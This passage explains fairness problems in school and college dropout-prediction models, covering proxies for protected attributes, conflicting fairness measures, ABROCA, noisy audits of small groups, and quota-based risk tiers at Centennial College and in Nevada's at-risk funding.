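One response to these problems is to keep group membership out of the model, as Montana's education agency did. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. However, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), other variables often carry the same information. A variable that correlates with a protected attribute, such as race or gender, is called a proxy. A first name can reveal gender by itself, and several variables combined can reveal a protected attribute even when none of them does alone.

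In student records, a postal code, first language or source of funding can work this way. McConvey and colleagues note that colleges that buy their predictions usually cannot check for this.

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) trained a model to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median, using only their law school admissions test score and undergraduate grades. She measured its performance with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

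The model was built to predict first-year grades, but it predicted whether a student was white much better (AUC 0.89) than it predicted grades (AUC 0.63). Using the same two variables, it predicted gender no better than chance (AUC 0.50).

White students made up 93% of Coston's data, and some records were missing, especially for non-white students, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. The model also failed Coston's formal test of whether it predicted academic success better than it predicted race. That result is weaker evidence than the AUC, because race is easy to guess when 93% of students are white, and a model that gave everyone the same score would also fail.

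Removing every proxy is rarely practical. Undergraduate grades carry information about race in Coston's data, but they are also evidence of how well a student has studied. She trained another version of the model to conceal race, which cut the correlation between its scores and race from 0.39 to 0.10. The scores' correlation with first-year grades also fell, from 0.22 to 0.16.

Removing protected attributes can also change little simply because they may not have predicted much. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) studied a large American public university with 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 online. They trained models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who enrolled in autumn 2018. One version used 58 variables, and the other left out gender, financial need, whether the student was the first in the family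 to attend college, and whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority.

| | With the four attributes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Campus: overall accuracy | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Campus: share of dropouts identified | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Online: overall accuracy | 75.8% | 75.6% |
| Online: share of dropouts identified | 67.3% | 67.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. To find out why, Yu and colleagues tried to predict dropout from the four attributes alone, and could explain almost none of it. They also tried to predict each attribute from the remaining variables, and found that only gender was plausibly encoded in them. Proxies were therefore only part of the explanation at this university. Leaving out the attributes did not make the errors more equal either. Among on-campus students, both versions of the model identified dropouts better in some groups than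 in others.

Later studies mostly agree that deleting a sensitive attribute has little effect, but the reasons vary. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) reports that leaving one out barely changed the models' performance. In one dataset, however, a stricter method that also removed gender's influence on the other variables made predictions much less accurate, especially in maths. This suggests that the other variables contained information about gender.

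*Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?* examined three years of dropout data from an Australian university and also found that excluding protected attributes made only a marginal difference to accuracy and fairness. Its explanation is that the effect depends on how closely the attribute relates to the outcome. *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* used national American data and found that the effect of including race and gender varied with the type of model and the cut-off. A school therefore cannot assume that another school's result will hold for its own students.

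### Whether to use group information

The best argument for including group information is that the same record can mean different things for different students. Suppose a maths test understates English learners' ability by 6 points. A model without language status would treat an English learner's 50 like anyone else's 50. If the model included language status, it could learn from past results that English learners who score 50 later do as well as classmates who score 56. It would then flag fewer English learners by mistake and let more of them into advanced classes.

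Here, group information raises the estimate for students in the lower-scoring group, whereas Kelley's formula lowers it. Which effect is stronger depends on how students with the same record but from different groups later perform. The results from Yu and colleagues give some evidence that the upward effect is stronger. When they added the four attributes to their model, students from groups with higher dropout rates generally moved down the list of predicted risk. Among 14,275 campus students, those who were the first in their family to attend college moved down by an average of 62 places. This suggests that they dropped out slightly less often than the model would have predicted from their records alone. The changes were too small to significantly change who was predicted to drop out.

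In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues cite a study by Jon Kleinberg and others in which leaving out race made predictions of college grades less accurate for minority students. Yu and colleagues add the political argument that deliberately ignoring race can look like a "colour-blind" policy that leaves existing inequality in place.

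Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, weigh these arguments against objections that a prediction that depends on race gives a teacher little to act on, that the categories are crude, and that the model may reinforce existing bias. Yu and colleagues also raise the concern that a college could label students "at risk" from their first day, even though they may have overcome more than their classmates to get there.

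Aigner and Cain point out a difficulty with the common objection that people deserve to be judged on their own characteristics and not on their group's. A test score is a student's own characteristic, but its predictive value comes from other people who had the same score. The same is true of Ines's absences and failed course in the Montana example. Unlike her race, though, these are things a counsellor can work on, by asking why she is missing school, arranging help with the course and seeing whether either changes.

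A school with enough evidence about what each student is doing has less reason to rely on group membership. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, tested this in a high-school statistics course where results were closely linked to students' backgrounds. Adding more data on students' learning activities reduced the potential bias from relying too heavily on demographic data. By the first unit review, the study's prediction models could identify at-risk students fairly across groups.

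More data does not always help, though. Yanagiura and colleagues studied 2,457 first-year students at a private university in Japan, initially using only information available when the students enrolled. Their model was less accurate for at-risk groups and underestimated the risk of some students in those groups who otherwise looked safe. Adding 33 measures of general skills, taken in the first weeks of term, made the predictions slightly better but did not close the gap. One possible reason for the different result is that a general skills test is a weaker measure of how a student is coping with a course than the student's work in that course.

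The case for using race to predict a student's results is therefore weak where it improves accuracy as little as it did at the university Yu and colleagues studied. The case is stronger where a school can show that a test or grade means something different for one group, though fixing the test would be better. Baker and colleagues conclude that, on balance, schools do more for fairness when they use demographic data to check a model's predictions than when they use it to make them. Schools need to have the data to run these checks. The Japanese university had no records of race, family income or whether students' parents had gone to college, so Yanagiura and colleagues could not check whether the model was less accurate for those groups.

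## Measuring whether a model's errors fall unequally on groups

A school that uses demographic data to check a model must first decide what to compare. Suppose a model covers two groups of 1,000 students each. Without help, 300 students in Group A and 100 in Group B would drop out. The model flags 360 students in Group A, of whom 180 would drop out, and 120 in Group B, of whom 60 would drop out.

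| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | flagged students / all students | 36% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / students who would graduate | 26% | 7% |
| Missed-student rate | missed students / students who would drop out | 40% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged students who would drop out / all flagged students | 50% | 50% |

The missed-student rate and the PPV are the same in both groups, but among students who would graduate anyway, those in Group A are almost four times as likely to be flagged.

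The false-alarm rate is the percentage of students flagged among those who would graduate. It is about 26% in Group A (180 of 700) and 7% in Group B (60 of 900). This rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are false alarms, which is 50% in both groups.

Researchers call equal flag rates statistical parity or demographic parity, and equal PPVs predictive parity. A model satisfies equalised odds if neither its false-alarm rate nor its missed-student rate differs between groups.

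A model is calibrated within groups if, in each group, its risk scores match the rate at which the predicted outcome occurs. Such a model can still have unequal PPVs, because the flagged students in one group may have risks far above the cut-off while those in the other are only just over it.

### Why the measures conflict

The gap in false alarms between Groups A and B follows from their base rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the relationship, where p is a group's base rate:

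false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × share of true cases caught

To see why, start with the future dropouts whom the model catches. For each of them, it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV students who would graduate, which is one student if the PPV is 50%. A group with more dropouts to catch therefore has more false alarms, and fewer graduates to spread them over. With 60% of true cases caught:

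Group A: (0.3 / 0.7) × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.26

Group B: (0.1 / 0.9) × 1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.07

If base rates differ between groups, a model with equal PPVs can have equal false-alarm rates or equal missed-student rates across those groups, but not both, unless it raises no false alarms or correctly flags no students.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. A school predicting dropout might want scores that are calibrated within each group, the same average risk score for future dropouts in both groups, and the same average risk score for future graduates in both groups. It can have all three only if the groups have equal dropout rates or the model predicts perfectly.

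The proof is short. In a calibrated model, a group's average risk equals its base rate. If future dropouts have an average risk of x and future graduates an average risk of y, then:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

The same x and y can work with two different values of p only if x − y equals 1. Since risks lie between 0 and 1, x must then be 1 and y must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Real scores are imperfect, so x, y or both must differ between the groups. For example, if future dropouts averaged a risk of 0.5 in both groups, future graduates would have to average 0.21 in Group A and 0.06 in Group B.

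Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Teachers judging risk without the software would face the same conflict, because the proof applies to any way of assigning risks.

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both findings were right. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs made unequal error rates unavoidable.

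There is similar disagreement about the error rates of Wisconsin's dropout predictions. Inside Higher Ed reports that, in earlier research on American college students who went on to earn a degree, most student-success algorithms predicted failure more often for racially minoritised students than for others. If racially minoritised students graduate at lower rates overall, even a model with equal PPVs across groups would show some of this gap.

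Unequal false-alarm rates therefore don't prove that a model is faulty, but the formula shows how large a gap the base rates can explain. If Group A's false-alarm rate were 40%, the base rates would account for only 26 of those 40 percentage points, and the school would need to find out why the model was performing differently for that group.

### Choosing which error to equalise

Forcing one measure to be equal across groups can leave more students without help. If the school kept the PPV at 50% and lowered Group A's false-alarm rate to Group B's 7%, it could catch only 47 of the 300 future dropouts in Group A, down from 180, and 133 more students would go without help.

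Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the school does with a flag. If it offers tutoring to flagged students, missed students matter most, and the model misses 40% in each group. If the school used the same list to keep students out of an advanced class, it would shut out 26% of Group A's future graduates and only 7% of Group B's. The same predictions are therefore reasonably fair for tutoring but unfair for the advanced class.

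Chouldechova makes the same distinction for courts. When a high score brings a longer sentence, the average sentences of two groups, among people who would not reoffend, differ by the added sentence length multiplied by the difference in the groups' false-alarm rates. Her analysis does not cover programmes in which a high score brings help.

Equal flag rates are hard to justify when a flag brings support. Giving each group 240 flags would take 120 away from the group with three times as many future dropouts. *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) mentions online data science courses in which women dropped out more often than men. A model with equal flag rates could not reflect that difference, so it would be less useful for helping those women. Equal rates make more sense for admissions, where a law or policy may require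 a college to admit students from different groups in equal proportions.

### Comparing groups at every cut-off

Every rate in the table above depends on the cut-off. Wu, Duan and Luo (2026), in *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, used students' first four weeks of activity to predict who would withdraw from courses at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. Raising the cut-off from 30% to 70% risk increased the PPV from 53% to 82% but reduced the share of withdrawals caught from 66% to 35%.

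A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between catching more students and raising more false alarms. Each point on the curve represents one cut-off, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of true cases caught on the vertical axis. The curve starts at a cut-off so high that the model flags nobody and ends at one so low that it flags everyone. A good model's curve rises steeply at first, because the students it rates as highest risk are mostly true cases.

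Suppose a morning class and an evening class each have two students who will drop out and three who will graduate. From highest risk to lowest, the model ranks them as follows:

- Morning: dropout, graduate, graduate, dropout, graduate
- Evening: graduate, dropout, dropout, graduate, graduate

| Students flagged in each class | Morning: false-alarm rate | Morning: share caught | Evening: false-alarm rate | Evening: share caught |
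|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The area under this curve (AUC) equals the share of dropout-graduate pairs that the model ranks correctly. In each class, the model ranks four of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.67 for both.

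The AUCs are equal, but the model ranks students differently in the two classes. If the school can help only one student in each class, it will reach a dropout in the morning class and a graduate in the evening class. If it can help three, it will reach both dropouts in the evening class but only one in the morning class. The ROC curves cross, and the differences cancel out when the school compares only the areas under them.

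Gardner and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this problem, the absolute between-ROC area, or ABROCA. It is the total area between the two curves, whichever is higher:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(x) − ROC₂(x)| dx

Here ROC(x) is the share of true cases that the model catches when the false-alarm rate is x. The two classes' curves are 0.5 apart over two-thirds of the horizontal axis, so the ABROCA is 0.33. It would be 0 if the curves were identical.

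ABROCA is useful when a college has not yet chosen a cut-off or plans to use several. But it depends only on how the model ranks students within each group. If the model added 20 percentage points to the risk of everyone in the morning class, ABROCA would not change, although the model might flag many more of them. Once a college has chosen a cut-off, it should also compare the groups' errors at that cut-off.

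A model that is equally poor for everyone can also have a low ABROCA. Gardner and colleagues tested five dropout models on 44 open online courses, comparing men and women, with gender inferred from names. The average ABROCA ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. The model with the lowest value had an average AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The most accurate model had an AUC of 0.72 and the second-lowest ABROCA, 0.028, so in these courses greater accuracy did not require a larger gap between men and women.

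### Why audits of small groups are unreliable

A gap in error rates between two classes of five students each could easily be chance. Error rates are averages, so they are noisier in small groups, just like the average scores of small schools. A missed-student rate depends only on the students who had the bad outcome, who may be a small part of the group. To estimate a missed-student rate of 40% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a school needs about 370 students who dropped out. If 10% of a group drops out, the group must have about 3,700 students.

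Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, simulated models that were equally accurate for two groups, so any gap was due to chance. In one simulation, the model misclassified 10% of students in each group. When the smaller group had 10 of the 1,000 students, its missed-student rate ranged from 11.5 percentage points below the larger group's to 18.8 points above it in the middle 90% of results. A researcher who ran a single audit could have reported bias in either direction.

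AUC gaps were even less stable when one outcome was rare. In one case, the smaller group had 10 students, the AUC was 0.6 for everyone, and only 10% of students had the rarer outcome. The estimated gap ranged from −0.56 to 0.40. The small group's AUC then comes from comparing one student with the other nine. When 40% of students had the rarer outcome, the range narrowed to −0.23 to 0.29.

Choi and colleagues also trained a model on the records of 3,630 college students. The model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of the women who dropped out and 61.6% of the men who did. The 95% confidence interval for this 6.3-point gap, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −2.8 to 15.3 points, which includes zero. The AUC was 0.03 higher for women, with an interval from just below 0 to 0.07.

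These intervals include zero, but that doesn't show the model is fair, because the data can't rule out a gap of 15 points in missed students, which would matter a great deal. Choi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report confidence intervals instead of relying on p-values, and to ask how biased a model is rather than whether it is biased. They also recommend larger groups and at least two measures.

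For groups that cannot be made larger, they suggest bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the existing data, with some students appearing more than once, and recalculating the gap each time. This helps show how uncertain an estimate is, but it adds no new students, so if the ten students in the data are unusual, every sample will be too. Collecting more data, however, can mean more surveillance of groups that already have reason to distrust institutions.

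ABROCA can't be negative, so random differences between the groups' ROC curves push it up and never cancel out. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated pairs of equally sized groups with identical true ROC curves, for which the correct value is 0.

| Students in the test data | Median ABROCA with no true difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 |
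| 500 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Chance alone produced ABROCA values as large as many that researchers might report as bias. The inflation was worse when one group was much smaller than the other or when the outcome was rare, both of which are common in dropout data. It was also worse when the two groups had similar AUCs, which is when ABROCA is supposed to be most useful.

A follow-up paper, *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025), offers a test for this. The researcher shuffles the group labels many times, calculates the ABROCA after each shuffle, and checks how often it exceeds the real one. The test avoids mistaking ordinary noise for bias, but it needs a lot of data to detect real gaps. With groups of equal size, an 80% chance of detecting an AUC gap of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 students in the test data, more than most studies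 of higher education have. A finding of "no significant bias" may therefore only mean that the study was too small to detect it.

The Open University study is an example of a careful audit. At a cut-off of 50%, the model flagged 24.1% of disabled students and 16.5% of others, although disability was not one of its inputs. Wu and colleagues estimated the gap at between 3.2 and 12.2 percentage points. The false-alarm rate was 8.6% for disabled students and 6.3% for others, but the interval for that difference included zero. The intervals for the differences in PPV and in the share of withdrawals caught also included zero.

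These figures also help explain the unequal flags. A group's withdrawal rate equals its flag rate times its PPV, divided by the share of actual withdrawals that the model caught. This gives about 37% for disabled students and 25% for others, so the model flagged the two groups roughly in proportion to how often they withdrew. The audit therefore gives a clear reason to ask why disabled students withdraw more often, but little evidence that the model makes more mistakes about them.

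### A large audit of knowledge tracing

With millions of predictions, researchers can detect much smaller gaps. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited deep knowledge tracing, in which a neural network predicts from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct. Learning software uses these predictions to infer which skills the student has mastered and to choose what to set next. The audit covered four network designs and two datasets: 15.9 million maths answers from 118,971 students on the Eedi platform, and about 167,000 assessment submissions from Open University students.

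On Eedi, all four designs predicted less accurately for students eligible for free school meals or the pupil premium, two British indicators of low family income. The ABROCA between these students and others was 0.018 for three designs and 0.023 for the fourth. When Dang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 200 times, no shuffle produced an ABROCA as large as the real one, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

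The design with the largest gap was also the most accurate overall. Unlike the others, it estimated the difficulty of each question. Without that feature, its accuracy and ABROCA both fell to about the level of the other designs. Here, unlike in the open online courses, higher accuracy came with a larger gap between groups.

It is less certain whether an ABROCA of about 0.02 matters in practice. The AUC was also about 0.02 lower for poorer students. Out of 100 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, the models would put about two more in the wrong order for these students than for their classmates. This difference is small, and if the software is only choosing the next practice question, the student's answer will soon provide new evidence.

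More worryingly, when Dang and colleagues used a 50% cut-off in the same audit to turn the predictions into "correct" or "incorrect", the larger of the two gaps in error rates between poorer students and their classmates was about 9 percentage points. Some gap was likely, since poorer students answered 53% of questions correctly and their classmates 60%. But a 9-point gap could affect many students if a school used the predictions to decide who moves on to harder work.

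The overall ABROCA also doesn't show how much the gap varies between topics. For the most accurate design, the worst of 195 maths skills had a value of 0.122. Many of the values for single skills are partly noise, since shuffled labels gave a median of 0.018, but the real median was higher, at 0.029. A student could therefore get noticeably worse predictions in some topics even though the overall gap is small.

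Dang and colleagues did not study the effects on students and do not claim immediate harm. The average gap on Eedi is weak evidence of harm by itself but a good reason to check particular topics and the decisions that depend on them. The findings also differed between the two datasets. Gender made almost no difference on Eedi, but the ABROCA between men and women at the Open University was 0.015 to 0.019. A vendor's clean audit at one institution is therefore poor evidence that its model will be fair at another. The Eedi result is also incomplete, because 71% of students had no record of family income.

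### When the recorded outcome is unfair

All these measures rely on the recorded outcome being correct, which is a problem if the record is biased for or against a group. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) describes automated essay scoring as predicting the score that a human grader would give. If the grader is too harsh on one group, software that copies the grader perfectly will appear to make no errors.

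Suppose two groups of 1,000 students take a course, and 200 in each group have not learned the material. The grader fails those 400 students and also 80 in the second group who have learned it. The table compares a model that predicts the grades perfectly with one that correctly identifies who has learned the material.

| Second group only | Model that predicts grades | Model that identifies learning |
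|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 280 | 200 |
| Missed-student rate according to the grades | 0% | 29% |
| Students flagged who had learned the material | 80 | 0 |

The model that reproduces the unfair grades passes every test, with an AUC of 1 and an ABROCA of 0. The model that is accurate about learning appears to miss 80 of the 280 failing students in the second group and none in the first, so an auditor would report it as biased. Those 80 students do need help, because they are going to fail, but they need someone to mark their work again rather than a remedial class, which would teach them what they already know.

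Chouldechova raises the same problem with crime data. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the data show only who gets caught. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group than another, an audit based on those records can mislead.

The choice of outcome can change the result even when marks are accurate. Dang and colleagues counted Open University assessments as correct if they scored at least 70, because almost everyone reached the official pass mark of 40. They repeated the audit with other thresholds. The gender gap was statistically significant at 40 and 70 but not at 60, and a gap by neighbourhood deprivation appeared at 40 but not at 70. The gaps were larger at 40, but so few students scored below 40 that chance may have inflated them.

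Graduation is harder to misrecord than learning, but it also depends on opportunity. A student who leaves because she can't pay her fees and one who leaves because he can't do the work have the same recorded outcome. If a model flags both, both predictions will count as correct in an audit, even if the college then offers both students tutoring. To find such problems, a college needs evidence from outside the model's data, such as interviews with students who left, or a second marker who grades a sample of work without seeing the names.

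## Turning scores into risk tiers and quotas

A school can set a cut-off at a fixed score, as Montana does when it labels students "at risk" above 0.15. It can also use a quota, which selects a fixed number or share of students, such as the bottom fifth. The two rules may select the same students in the year a school adopts them, but they can soon select different ones.

### Fixed levels and fixed numbers

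Suppose that in a district of 1,000 students, 350 have at least a 20% risk of not graduating, 200 have at least a 30% risk and 50 have at least a 60% risk. One rule flags everyone with a risk of 30% or more, while another flags the 200 students with the highest risks. The table shows what happens if every student's risk halves or rises by half.

| | Flags under the 30% rule | Flags under the quota | Lowest risk that gets a flag under the quota |
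|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 200 | 30% |
| Every risk halves | 50 | 200 | 15% |
| Every risk rises by half | 350 | 200 | 45% |

In the good year, the quota puts 150 students whose risk is below 30% on the list. In the bad year, it leaves out 150 students whose risk is 30% or higher. A district that used the size of its list to report how many students were at risk would report 20% in all three cases, regardless of whether students were doing better or worse.

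Under a quota, whether a student is flagged also depends on other students' risk scores. Suppose Omar has a risk of 31% and ranks 195th, so he just makes the list. Over the next year nothing changes for him, but ten students who ranked below him have a bad year and their risk rises above his. He now ranks 205th and loses his flag, although he needs help as much as before and would have kept the flag under the 30% rule.

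A quota also makes some errors unavoidable. If 26 of every 100 students will leave and a college flags 23, it will miss at least 3 of those who leave, even if its ranking is perfect. If only 15 will leave, at least 8 of the 23 flags will be false alarms.

Quotas are popular for practical reasons. An adviser with time for forty students needs a list of forty, and a legislature needs to know what a programme will cost. A quota also works with any score that ranks students correctly, whereas a fixed level makes sense only if a 30% risk means the same thing every year. A college with limited staff could combine the two by counting everyone above a fixed level and then helping those with the highest risks first. It would then at least have a record of how many students it had to turn away.

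### Three tiers at an Ontario college

Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, uses quotas to sort new students into three risk tiers. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the college's early warning system from its data and design documents. They had 102,353 student records from 2011 to 2019, 61,375 for domestic students and 40,978 for international students.

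The system has a separate model for each of these two populations. Both models estimate a student's chance of completing the programme in the time allowed, using facts the college knows at enrolment, including age, gender, funding source and whether the student is the first in the family to attend college. McConvey and colleagues trained their copy of the system on older records and analysed its predictions for 15,461 later students.

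| Tier | Share of students | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Top 50% | Above about 0.8 |
| Medium risk | Next 27% | About 0.4 to 0.8 |
| High risk | Bottom 23% | Below about 0.4 |

About 21% of the high-risk students succeeded, so their labels were false alarms. The share was much higher in Wisconsin, where 70% of high-risk students graduated on time. One reason for the difference is that failure is more common at the college, where 67% of domestic students and 85% of international students completed their programmes. If those rates also held for the 15,461 students, about 4,000 of them did not finish, of whom about 2,800 were in the high-risk tier and 1,200 were in the medium and low tiers.

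The college may make these figures look better than they are by counting transfers and changes of programme as failures, along with withdrawals and failed courses. If a student was predicted to fail and left for a better programme elsewhere, the prediction would count as correct, though she may never have needed an adviser. Both models also relied heavily on the type and length of the programme, so a student's tier partly reflects the programme. If most students on one diploma are rated high-risk, the college might do better to review the diploma than to call in each student.

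### Which students the models missed

McConvey and colleagues count success as the positive outcome, so their "false positives" are missed students and their "false negatives" are false alarms. The table restates their error rates for the models' yes-or-no predictions, before they are divided into tiers.

| Group | Domestic: missed | Domestic: false alarms | International: missed | International: false alarms |
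|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 32% | 10% | 26% | 5% |
| Men | 23% | 17% | 18% | 8% |
| Aged 19–20 | 20% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| Aged 21–25 | 29% | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| Aged 31–35 | 41% | 7% | 29% | 5% |
| Aged 36–40 | 61% | 8% | 70% | 2% |

The paper's accuracy figures confirm this reading. Among domestic women, 73% completed. If the model was right about 90% of them and about 68% of the others, its accuracy was:

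0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.68 = 0.84

This is the figure the paper reports. If its false positives were false alarms, the same sum would give 0.74.

The model predicted success for over 60% of the domestic students aged 36 to 40 who failed, so it flagged too few older students. The paper's abstract correctly calls older students under-identified, but its discussion is less clear. It cites the same rate as a sign that the model treats age as a risk, which suggests that older students get too many flags.

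This probably happens because students aged 26 and over completed more often than those aged 20 or under, so a model trained on their records would tend to rate an older student as safe. A struggling 38-year-old is then rated safe because of her age group's good record, and no adviser calls her. The 61% may be imprecise because there are probably few new students in their late thirties, but among domestic students the missed-student rate at ages 31–35 is already double the rate at 19–20.

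Women have the same problem to a smaller degree. Domestic men got more false alarms than women, but they also failed to complete more often (41% compared with 27%). Together with the table, these rates imply that about 76% of the flags on domestic men and about 72% of those on women were correct, so a flag was no more likely to be wrong for a domestic man than for a woman. The women who failed without being flagged have a stronger complaint than the men who were flagged wrongly.

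Among students who did not complete, international students were 1.12 times as likely as domestic students to be placed in the high-risk tier. The abstract also says that the system disproportionately flags international students, but that holds only within this group. Because most international students finish, the error rates above imply that the models flagged a much smaller share of international students than of domestic students overall.

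McConvey and colleagues argue that the tiers make the gaps between groups larger than the predictions alone would. Among students who did not complete, 74% of men and 63% of women were in the high-risk tier, a gap of 11 percentage points. But in the yes-or-no predictions, the gap between men and women was already 9 points for domestic students and 8 for international ones, so the tiers seem to have added little to it.

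Two other comparisons in the paper are weaker still. It compares the 1.12 ratio for international students with a ratio of 1.08 in the models' accuracy, but accuracy is a different measure, and the reported accuracies of 91% and 82% give a ratio of 1.11. It also reports that 94% of students aged 25 or under were high-risk, compared with 75% of those over 35. These can hardly be shares of all students in those age groups, because the high-risk tier contains only 23% of students overall.

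### Uncertainty read as moderate need

The paper's criticism of the middle tier is more convincing. A student with a predicted success of 0.41 is about three times as likely to leave as one with 0.80, yet the system labels both "medium risk" and treats them alike. The label mostly means that the model could not predict how the student would do, but according to McConvey and colleagues, staff take it to mean that the student needs moderate help.

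If 100 students each have a predicted success of 0.6 and the prediction is calibrated, 60 of them will finish without help and 40 will not. Perhaps nobody in the group has a moderate problem. If the college offers all 100 a single study-skills workshop, 60 of them get help they don't need, and the other 40 may get much less than they need.

McConvey and colleagues also call this tier badly calibrated, because its Brier score is 0.18 and that of the low-risk tier is 0.04. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. It rises when outcomes are hard to predict, even if every probability is right. For the 100 students above, whose probabilities are exactly right, it would be:

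0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

A score of 0.18 therefore does not prove poor calibration, but it does show how uncertain the predictions are, which is the paper's main point about the tier. The easiest response to that uncertainty is to find out more about the students. An adviser would learn more from a short conversation in the third week, or from the first marked assignment, than from a student's tier.

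McConvey and colleagues studied a copy of the system, which may differ from the one the college runs. They also had no data on the support students received. They estimate that the gap between men and women leads to about 300 more men a year being labelled for intensive help, but some of those men may never have been contacted. They suggest replacing the quotas with calibrated cut-offs or calibrating the scores separately for each group. A later study at an Ontario college tried corrections after the model had produced its scores.

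### Nevada's bottom fifth

Nevada uses a quota to allocate some of its school funding. In 2019 its legislature passed a funding formula that gives schools extra money for English learners, gifted students and "at-risk" students. At first, at-risk students were those who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, more than 240,000 students. A 2023 law changed the definition to the fifth of students who most need help to graduate.

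The number of at-risk students then fell to about 63,000, while the extra money for each rose from about $300 to almost $3,000, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*. Concentrating the money on fewer students explains only part of that rise. At $300 each, 240,000 students would bring schools $72 million, or about $1,100 each for 63,000 students, so the rest of the increase must have come from a larger budget.

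To find the bottom fifth, the state uses a score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds its student records. A machine-learning model combines about 75 facts about each student, such as grades, absences and changes of address, into a score from 50 to 150. A lower score means a lower chance of graduating on time. Each October, the education department finds the cutoff score for the lowest fifth of students statewide and counts how many in each district are at or below it, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research organisation WestEd for the state's Commission on School Funding.

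That cut-off has been 72 because the bottom fifth ended there, not because anyone chose it as the point at which students start to need help. In fiscal year 2025, each at-risk student brought a district 35% of the state's basic amount of $9,414, or about $3,294. Students who were also English learners or in special education brought the funding for those groups instead, so more students had low scores than brought at-risk funding.

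Tanner and colleagues found that in 2023–24 the score put 46% of Black students in the at-risk group, compared with 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students. It also put 24% of boys and 17% of girls in that group. When Nevada first adopted the score, its inputs included race and gender. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reports that the model no longer uses them, but many of the remaining inputs could carry some of the same information.

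These flag rates cannot show whether the score is wrong more often for one group than another. To find out, the state would have to follow students with high and low scores until they graduate or leave, and a child who was in third grade in 2023–24 will not finish school until 2033. Because a flag here also brings funding, the high rate for Black students directs money to their schools, while a struggling White or Asian student who scores 73 brings no funding.

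### The case for a narrower target

Tanner and colleagues think the score is better targeted than the usual measures of need. Most states base at-risk funding on family poverty, which assumes that every poor student needs the same extra help. In Nevada, 82% of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches in 2023–24, and the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) called that measure "overly broad". The score identifies a smaller group as at risk, 96% of whom also qualified for the lunches.

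An alternative is direct certification, which automatically qualifies children for free lunches if their families receive benefits such as food aid. It would cover about 150,000 students. If the state spread the same money across all of them, funding would be about $1,400 per student instead of $3,294, which might be too little to pay for much tutoring or counselling.

In maths, 70% of at-risk students scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 32% of other students. In English, the figures were 60% and 26%. Some of this overlap between at-risk status and low test scores is built in, because the model uses academic performance to calculate the risk score. Tanner and colleagues also assume, in arguing for precision, that the score predicts graduation accurately, and the overlap with test results does not establish that.

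The students at highest risk do not always gain the most from help. Tanner and colleagues compared schools just inside and just outside Nevada's lowest rating, which brings extra support. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, that support raised scores, but at-risk students gained somewhat less than their schoolmates. This support is separate from at-risk funding. In April 2026, the officials reviewing the at-risk definition were still waiting for data on what at-risk funding had achieved, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

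### A third of the list in one year

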